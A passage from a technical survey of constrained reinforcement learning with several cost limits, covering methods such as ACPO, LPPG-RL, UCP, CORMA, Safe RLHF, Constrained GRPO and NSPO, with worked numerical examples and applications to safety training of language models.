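Ma and colleagues tested ACPO on a simulated four-legged robot with eight costs. ACPO earned a normalised reward of 0.93, while the learner it was built on earned 0.85 with fixed limits and 0.86 with limits that tightened on a preset schedule. All the methods met every limit, and five of the eight costs stayed near zero throughout. The test therefore supports changing the budget during training, but it involved no incompatible limits.

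ACPO finishes only when its budget equals the desired limit, so it would run indefinitely if the limits were incompatible. In the delivery example, step 2 would push the robot towards the fast gait until the lateness limit held. After that, only energy would count, and step 2 would push the robot back towards the slow gait. The policy would hover around $p=0.6$, or around $p=0.25$ if energy were measured in units one tenth the size.

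### Strict priorities

A designer may know which limit matters most without being able to say how much more it matters. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) ranks the objectives and allows no trade-offs between ranks. It keeps the policies that are best on the top objective, within a small tolerance, then the best of those on the next objective, and so on. This ordering is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones are equal.

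LPPG-RL applies this idea to gradients. Let $g_1,\dots,g_M$ be the gradients of the objectives, with the most important first. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a number $N$ between 1 and $M$ at random, and ignore all objectives below rank $N$.
2. Find the direction closest to $g_N$ that lowers none of the top $N$ objectives, to first order:
$$\min_x\;\lVert x-g_N\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^{\top}x\ge0\;\text{ for }i=1,\dots,N .$$
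3. If the only solution is $x=0$, reduce $N$ by one and try again.
4. Move the policy along $x$.

To find the direction in step 2, LPPG-RL uses Dykstra's variant of alternating projections. It starts with $x=g_N$ and a stored correction $r_i=0$ for each objective. For each objective in turn, it computes

$$y=x+r_i,\qquad x\leftarrow y-\frac{\min(0,\,g_i^{\top}y)}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\,g_i,\qquad r_i\leftarrow y-x,$$

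and it repeats the cycle until $x$ stops changing. (The formula in the paper leaves out the minimum, so it would also remove the part of a direction that helps objective $i$.)

Qiu and colleagues treat safety requirements as rewards to maximise. For a limit, the objective could be $-\max(0,e_k)$, where $e_k$ is the excess, so that it no longer affects the update once the limit holds. Suppose the two-cost numerical example ranks cost 1 first, cost 2 second and the reward last. Both limits are broken, so the gradients are

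$$g_1=-b_1=(-1,0),\qquad g_2=-b_2=(0.6,-0.8),\qquad g_3=g=(0.8,0.6).$$

If the random draw is $N=3$, LPPG-RL starts from the reward gradient $(0.8,0.6)$. The projection for cost 1 gives $(0,0.6)$, and the one for cost 2 then gives $(0.288,0.216)$, which is the original gradient at 36% of its length. Each further cycle shrinks the vector by the same factor, so it converges to zero. This happens because no step can raise the reward without raising one of the costs.

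If the draw is $N=2$, LPPG-RL starts from $(0.6,-0.8)$ and removes the part that would raise cost 1. This leaves $(0,-0.8)$, which lowers cost 2 without changing cost 1. If the draw is $N=1$, the policy moves along $(-1,0)$, which lowers cost 1 but raises cost 2. The random draw keeps every rank in training but leaves the lower ranks unprotected in some updates.

The paper's convergence theorem provides little assurance here, because it requires the step size to be at most

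$$\min_i\frac{2\,g_i^{\top}x}{L_i\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

where $L_i$ limits the curvature of objective $i$. For the direction $(0,-0.8)$, $g_1^{\top}x$ is zero, so the largest permitted step is also zero. The same happens whenever the projection removes a conflict exactly, which is its purpose.

Qiu and colleagues tested LPPG-RL on a simulated navigation task. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. With one goal, LPPG-RL completed all three subtasks, while two earlier lexicographic methods reached the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. With two goals, it reached both and earned a higher return from whichever goal had priority. Without the random draw, LPPG-RL failed to reach the higher-priority goal.

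LPPG-RL completed every subtask in all these tests, so the tests do not show how well it handles incompatible objectives. With one goal, its projections took 0.9 milliseconds per update, compared with 18 for the fastest general solver, but this advantage disappeared with 100 goals.

### Who decides which limit gives way

The table shows what the different rules would choose for the delivery robot if both gaits earned the same reward.

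| Rule | Share of fast trips | Average lateness (limit 4) | Average energy (limit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shift of visit frequencies | 48% | 5.17 | 3.93 |
| Same, with the fast gait listed twice | 52% | 4.78 | 4.09 |
| Equal quadratic prices | 55% | 4.48 | 4.21 |
| Energy price four times as high | 46% | 5.37 | 3.85 |
| Lateness has priority | 60% | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| Energy has priority | 25% | 7.50 | 3.00 |

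With operator splitting, the designer does not have to weight or rank the limits. The result does not depend on the units of the costs, because the method measures the shift in visit frequencies, but it does depend on how the designer describes the actions. If the model lists the fast gait as two separate actions with identical effects, the smallest shift makes the robot use that gait more often, although nothing about the robot has changed. The distance measure therefore favours some policies over others, even though nobody deliberately chose that preference.

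Weighting violations of the limits makes the judgement explicit and allows compromises, but the designer has to decide how many units of energy are worth a minute of delay. Ranking the limits requires less information and is easier to explain, but it is much more rigid. If energy ranks first, the robot will accept any delay to avoid a tiny excess in energy use. Such strict priority may be right for a limit on collisions but not for one on comfort.

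The smallest shift and the quadratic penalties both break both limits, even though the robot could keep either one on its own. Rousseas and colleagues criticise relaxation because it can break many constraints slightly when the designer would rather enforce as many as possible. They divide the constraints into hard ones, which always apply, and soft ones, which the controller may drop. Finding the largest compatible set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Twenty soft constraints have more than a million subsets, and in reinforcement learning, testing even one subset could take a full training run.

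### Choosing the limits after training

Designers can choose limits more easily after seeing how much each one reduces reward. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) train a single policy that accepts different budgets as inputs. Their method, UCP, gives the policy the cost accumulated so far minus the budget. During training, each episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, and the Lagrange multiplier also depends on that budget. The designer can then change the budget without retraining, within the range the policy has learned to handle.

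UCP also uses a stricter constraint than a limit on the average. If $G$ is the total cost of an episode and $b$ is the budget, it requires

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,G-b)\big]\le0,$$

so cheap episodes cannot make up for expensive ones. The left-hand side is never negative, so no policy can meet this constraint with room to spare, and Slater's condition fails by design. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a small tolerance when they update the multiplier. With a budget of 25 on a single-cost driving task, UCP exceeded the budget in 9% of episodes, compared with 36% for a version that constrained the average.

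The version for several constraints has a separate budget, cost estimate and multiplier for each cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested it on CarGoal2, where a simulated car drives to a goal while avoiding hazardous areas and vases. The costs measure time in those areas, vase contact and vase movement. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Budgets (hazards, vase contact, vase movement) | Return | Hazard cost | Contact cost | Movement cost |
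|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | -0.33 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.17 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.99 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 |

Relaxing only the hazard budget raised the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89, still far below the new budget of 25, probably because the other two budgets still constrained the car. Relaxing only the budget for vase contact barely changed that cost, since contact is rare. The return rose by 2.5, but results varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain.

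The budgets also interact. Relaxing the hazard budget alone raised the return by 2.7, and relaxing the vase movement budget alone raised it by 6.9. These gains add up to 9.6, but relaxing both budgets raised the return by 13.6. A designer who tested one budget at a time would therefore underestimate the benefit of relaxing both.

With all budgets at zero, the car still incurred costs and earned almost no reward. A car that never moved would probably incur no costs, so the failure seems to come from the learned policy or the tolerance, not from impossible limits. The table alone is not enough to tell which of the two is responsible.

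CORMA, a method by Ni and colleagues, also accepts new budgets after training, but it learns offline, from a fixed dataset. This makes changing the budgets harder, because the data may contain no behaviour that suits the new combination. Ni and colleagues sorted combinations by their distance from those in the training data, and found that a standard transformer broke the limits badly on the distant ones. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a faster type of sequence model, reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

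CORMA combines the reward predictions of its separate networks, one per cost, into a single target. Each prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and a further network sets its weight $\alpha_i$ from the current state and all the remaining budgets. CORMA multiplies the distributions together, each raised to the power of its weight, which gives a new normal distribution with mean

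$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\alpha_i/\sigma_i^2}.$$

It then draws the reward target from this distribution. Ni and colleagues train the action network first, then the prediction networks, and finally the network that sets the weights. They report that CORMA chooses actions with 37% less delay than transformer-based methods and adapts better to unfamiliar budgets.

The combined target is still a compromise between the predictions. Suppose a loose budget allows a reward of about 20, with a standard deviation of 2, and a tight budget allows about 10, with a standard deviation of 1. Equal weights give an average target of 12, which is probably too high for the tight budget. Giving the tight budget 90% of the weight lowers the target to 10.3.

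Budgets that cannot be met together are a harder case. Each prediction network receives the history of only one cost, so it can correctly predict a good reward for a budget that is attainable alone. For the delivery robot, one network would predict a good reward under a lateness limit of 4 minutes, and another would do so under an energy limit of 3 units. The network that sets the weights receives both budgets, but it can only shift the target between the two predictions. CORMA would still produce a target and an action, without warning that the budgets are incompatible.

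## Several constraints in training language models and other large models

Developers of language models also want high reward within limits. A chatbot should give useful answers without assisting crimes, revealing private information or spreading hatred. Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, and the prompt is its starting state.

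### Safe RLHF and its single cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated harm as a cost and set a limit on it. Their annotators ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. Annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

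The cost model $C(x,y)$ scores response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its training loss is

$$\ell\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_l)\big)+\ell\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big)+\ell\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term makes the cost follow the rankings. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

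Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead, requiring $\mathbb E[C(x,y)]+d\le0$, where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. They enforce this limit with a single Lagrange multiplier.

"Safe RLHF" fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and the share of harmful responses on its test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Part of this improvement probably came from new training prompts, because from the second round the researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. Separately, they tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as a Lagrange multiplier adjusted during training.

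A model can meet a limit on one average cost and still produce harmful responses. With $d=0$, nine responses with a cost of $-1$ offset one with a cost of 9, which the cost model rates as almost certainly harmful. Because the cost merges all 14 categories, a model could also meet the limit by insulting people less, even if it revealed more private information.

### What separate costs would require

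A separate cost for each category would let a developer set a stricter limit on help with violence than on rudeness, and see which limit the model breaks. Some evidence suggests that the categories also differ inside the model. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found that internal signals specific to one category affect whether a model refuses, even without the component that all harmful prompts share.

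Each cost would need its own training data. The 14 categories guide the annotators, but they rank responses by overall harmlessness. Training a separate cost model for each category would require labels for that category and, with the same loss, rankings within it. Rare harms would be the hardest to learn. If 1% of prompts involve a category, a batch of 500 contains about five relevant examples, so the estimate of that cost would be very noisy.

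More constraints also require more computation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF is already computationally demanding because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Using 14 separate cost models would raise the total from three models to 16, although one network with 14 outputs would need much less computation. Methods that compare cost gradients also need more memory. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so 14 gradients take 196 gigabytes.

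Much of the later work still uses a single cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) both formulate the problem using one cost and one threshold. The second also lists several successors to Safe RLHF, one of which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee.

*MultiRisk* (2025) applies three limits to a language model, two on safety risks and one on a measure of uncertainty, without training the model. It scores each response and replaces it with a refusal if any score exceeds its threshold. One of the safety scores is an average over non-violent crime, defamation and privacy, so a low score in one category can offset a high score in another.

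Because a language model can refuse to answer, its constraints are also less likely to be jointly infeasible than a robot's. A model that refuses everything meets most limits on harmful content, however strict they are. The limits can become incompatible when some of them require an answer. For example, if someone asks what to do after an overdose, refusing may withhold urgent first aid, but a detailed answer may reveal a lethal dose. If a developer limits the rates of both kinds of failure, there may be no response policy that meets both limits.

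### GRPO and the shared denominator

Dai and colleagues trained their model with PPO, which needs a critic. For a language model, the critic is usually another large network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper by Shao and colleagues, removes it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

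$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

GRPO limits large changes in probability, as PPO does, and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to this method. Each cost is 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so its limit is the share of responses allowed to break that rule. The cost multipliers $\lambda_k$ and the reward weight $\lambda_R$ add up to 1.

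The obvious approach combines the reward and the costs before normalising:

$$S_i=\lambda_RR_i-\sum_k\lambda_kC_{k,i},\qquad A_i=\frac{S_i-\operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(S)} .$$

To see what this does, let $Z_{R,i}$ and $Z_{k,i}$ be the reward and costs after standardising each one separately, by subtracting its group mean and dividing by its group standard deviation. Then

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda_R\operatorname{std}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(S)}\,Z_{R,i}-\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k\operatorname{std}(C_k)}{\operatorname{std}(S)}\,Z_{k,i} .$$

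The weight on each term depends on how much that term varies within the group, and the denominator depends on every multiplier. Raising one multiplier usually increases $\operatorname{std}(S)$ and so shrinks the weight on everything else. Constrained GRPO avoids this by standardising first and combining afterwards:

$$A_i=\lambda_RZ_{R,i}-\sum_k\lambda_kZ_{k,i} .$$

A group of four responses shows the difference. The multipliers do not have to add up to 1 here, which isolates the effect of the denominator. The reward weight and $\lambda_1$ stay at 1, while $\lambda_2$ rises from 1 to 4. The last four columns give each response's advantage.

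| Response | Reward | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Combine first, $\lambda_2=1$ | Combine first, $\lambda_2=4$ | Standardise first, $\lambda_2=1$ | Standardise first, $\lambda_2=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | -0.65 | -1 | -4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.53 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | -0.82 | 0.22 | -1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | -0.82 | -1.09 | -1 | -4 |

The reward has a standard deviation of 1, and each cost has a standard deviation of 0.5. When the reward and costs are combined before standardisation, $\operatorname{std}(S)$ rises from 1.22 to 2.29, so the weight on standardised cost 1 falls from 0.41 to 0.22 even though $\lambda_1$ has not changed. When they are standardised first, that weight stays at 1.

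Girgis and colleagues say that the denominator also changes the weights of the other terms relative to each other. This happens only when training averages over several prompts. Within a single group, the denominator divides all the terms by the same number, so in the example the reward has twice the weight of cost 1 both before and after the change. Suppose a second group has the same spread of rewards but no variation in either cost. Its reward weight is 1 whatever the multipliers are. Averaged over the two groups, the reward has 4.4 times the weight of cost 1 when $\lambda_2=1$ and 6.6 times when $\lambda_2=4$.

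Standardising first also has side effects. If one response in a group of 16 breaks a rule, its standardised cost is 3.9, but if half break it, each violator's cost is only 1. If all 16 break it, their costs are identical, so the group provides no signal about that rule, however large the multiplier. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly.

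Standardising also does not resolve conflict between costs. Response C breaks the first limit and earns little reward. But it meets the second limit, so with $\lambda_2=4$ it has a positive advantage under either rule, and training would make it more likely.

### Where Constrained GRPO has been tested

The first test used an agent crossing a grid, not a language model. The agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. Standardising first made training more stable across five seeds and let the agent use the violations it was allowed. Combining first pushed both violation rates close to zero, even though the multipliers were small.

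The second test used Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that processes images and text, to plan routes for a car in the NAVSIM driving benchmark. Three constraints required the car to avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area and keep to the correct direction, each in 99% of cases. The table shows how often it met each requirement in the benchmark's real driving scenes. The overall score also rewards progress and comfort.

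| Method | No collision | Drivable area | Direction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |

Standardising first improved all three rates, some slightly and others clearly, but met none of the 99% targets. PPO caused fewer collisions and scored higher overall in the benchmark's harder, synthetic scenes (0.536 against 0.516), but it requires training a critic.

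The third test did use language models, but its constraints did not concern harm. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, while the constraints required correct answers, a set format and whole numbers. With 3 billion parameters, standardising first gave 80.2% correct answers, combining first gave 75.1%, and PPO with multipliers gave 64.2%. With 7 billion, the figures were 88.7%, 73.1% and 89.1%, respectively.

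Girgis and colleagues chose correctness targets of 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes, because a target that is too high may be infeasible for a small model. The models met these targets on the training problems but not on the test problems. Girgis and colleagues also warn that one infeasible constraint can stall progress on all the others, because their multipliers are normalised and raising one weight lowers the rest. With a reward and three costs, the weights are proportional to $e^{z}$ for four adjustable numbers $z$. If one constraint's $z$ rises to 5 while the others stay at 0, that constraint takes 98% of the total weight.

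Other recent methods for language models change the gradients instead. *ORPG* (2026) computes a separate policy gradient for each reward and reconciles them into one update. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies CAGrad, one of the multi-task rules described earlier, directly to losses based on human preferences. Both methods balance objectives but do not enforce limits.

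### Optimistic updates for a stable final model

Lagrangian training can oscillate, and its usual guarantees do not cover the last policy, which is normally the one a developer releases. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address this with a method that anticipates the next update. It allows several objectives with fixed weights, several constraints with a multiplier each, and a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Each round has four steps:

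1. Predict the next policy by updating the current one with the previously predicted multipliers.
2. Predict the next multipliers by updating the current ones with the excesses of the previously predicted policy.
3. Go back to the current policy and update it with the newly predicted multipliers.
4. Go back to the current multipliers and update them with the excesses of the newly predicted policy.

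A two-variable problem shows why prediction helps. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it, so the solution is $x=y=0$. With ordinary simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the pair spirals outwards to about 145 times its starting distance from the solution after 1,000 rounds. With optimistic steps of the same size, the distance falls below 1% of its starting value in the same number of rounds.

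For policies that can take any probabilities, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]+\lVert\lambda^*-\lambda_t\rVert^2\;\le\;B\rho^{\,t},\qquad\rho<1,$$

where $B$ is a constant and $\pi_t$ and $\lambda_t$ are the actual policy and multipliers after $t$ rounds. The last policy therefore approaches the best feasible one at a steady geometric rate. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least some positive number $p_{\min}$. Redundant costs complicate the guarantee, because if two costs are identical, only the sum of their optimal multipliers is fixed. There is then no single $\lambda^*$, and the bound can at best describe the distance to one of many solutions.

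For neural networks, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, under further assumptions about the network and the errors in each update. The size of the neighbourhood depends on $p_{\min}$, the probability of the least likely response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, $p_{\min}$ is at most $10^{-450}$, so the guarantee may allow a large error in practice.

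The experiments by Li and colleagues used only one constraint. They trained Alpaca-7B with the reward model and the cost model from Safe RLHF. They kept the ordinary PPO policy update and made only the multiplier update optimistic, replacing its gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. If $g_t$ is the current excess, these updates sum to the accumulated excess plus the current excess. This is essentially the integral and proportional control that Stooke and colleagues proposed, applied to the logarithm of the multiplier.

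The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the model trained with ordinary updates became less safe by the end of training. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the optimistic version would compare with a well-tuned baseline. They also scored the final responses with learned reward and cost models instead of human judges.

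### Protecting general ability

Safety training can also make a language model worse at mathematics, programming or following instructions, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents NSPO, a method intended to prevent this loss by restricting the safety gradient. NSPO builds on GRPO and uses a safety classifier as its only reward.

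Before training, NSPO runs 1,000 prompts about common sense, mathematics and code through the original model. For each weight matrix $W$, it collects the input vectors as the columns of a matrix $K$, so the outputs are $WK$. Adding $\Delta$ to $W$ does not change these outputs if $\Delta K=0$, meaning that $\Delta$ lies in the null space of $K$.

NSPO finds this space from the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$ with eigenvalues close to zero. If $U$ contains these eigenvectors and $G$ is the safety gradient for $W$, the projected gradient is $GUU^{\top}$. When the eigenvalues are exactly zero, a step of size $\eta$ gives

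$$(W-\eta\,GUU^{\top})K=WK .$$

If every changed matrix satisfies this, every layer's output on the sampled prompts stays the same. For example, if general prompts activate only the first of two inputs, the projection changes a gradient of $(0.4,0.3)$ to $(0,0.3)$. The inner product of $G$ and $GUU^{\top}$ is $\lVert GUU^{\top}\rVert^2$, so the projected step still improves safety to first order unless the projection removes the gradient entirely.

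Few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so NSPO treats those up to 0.0005 as zero and only approximately preserves outputs on the sample prompts. It does not directly protect outputs on other general prompts. Using more sample prompts preserved general ability better but made the model less safe, because it left fewer directions for the safety update.

Niu and colleagues tested NSPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three rows of the table show the percentage of harmful responses (lower is better), and the other rows show scores on general tasks (higher is better).

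| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 5.7 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |

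NSPO had the best or tied-best result on five of the seven safety benchmarks with each model, and most scores for general ability barely changed. An ablation supports the projection. GRPO without a KL penalty became safe but lost general ability, and adding the penalty preserved that ability but left the model much less safe. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less convincing, because that baseline raised Llama's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 7.5% to 41.3%. This suggests that the method or its settings did not suit a model that already had safety training.

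### Conflict among safety costs

NSPO addresses the conflict between safety and general skill. The developer wants to improve safety and keep general skill as it is, so it makes sense to remove every change that affects general tasks. When two safety limits are violated, however, both costs must fall, and protecting one cost from change would leave its limit violated. In the numerical example, removing from $-b_1$ the part that affects cost 2 would lower cost 1 but keep cost 2 exactly 0.05 over its limit.

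*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the cosine between safety gradients and gradients for other tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine fluctuated around zero and was often negative, which means the gradients conflicted. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measured this kind of conflict separately for each attention head, a small component of the network, so that training could treat heads differently.

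No 2026 paper appears to measure gradient conflict among several safety costs in a language model, though a paper on another subject could include such a measurement. The nearest result comes from *When Safety Collides* (2026), which examined a method that steers an image generator away from chosen categories of harm. In one comparison, steering away from a single category left 3.2% of outputs harmful, while steering away from all categories at once left 48.8%. The directions for different categories partly cancelled when the method averaged them. But this method steers each image during generation, so the result does not show whether training gradients would conflict.

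Conflict between gradients is also hard to measure in a large model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction back to a model's weights before safety training. Over all parameters, the cosine was only about 0.006 even when the two were meaningfully related. It was larger and easier to interpret over just the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most. A threshold of $-0.5$, like the one used for GradS in the numerical example, might therefore never detect a conflict when the cosine is computed over all of a language model's parameters.

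If cost gradients are nearly at right angles, projecting them against each other changes almost nothing. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found this in a model that both interprets and generates images, where the main problem was that one gradient was much larger than the other. Repairing violations jointly would still help, because with 14 equal violations whose gradients are equal in length and at right angles, it shortens the path by a factor of 3.7 compared with repairing them one at a time.
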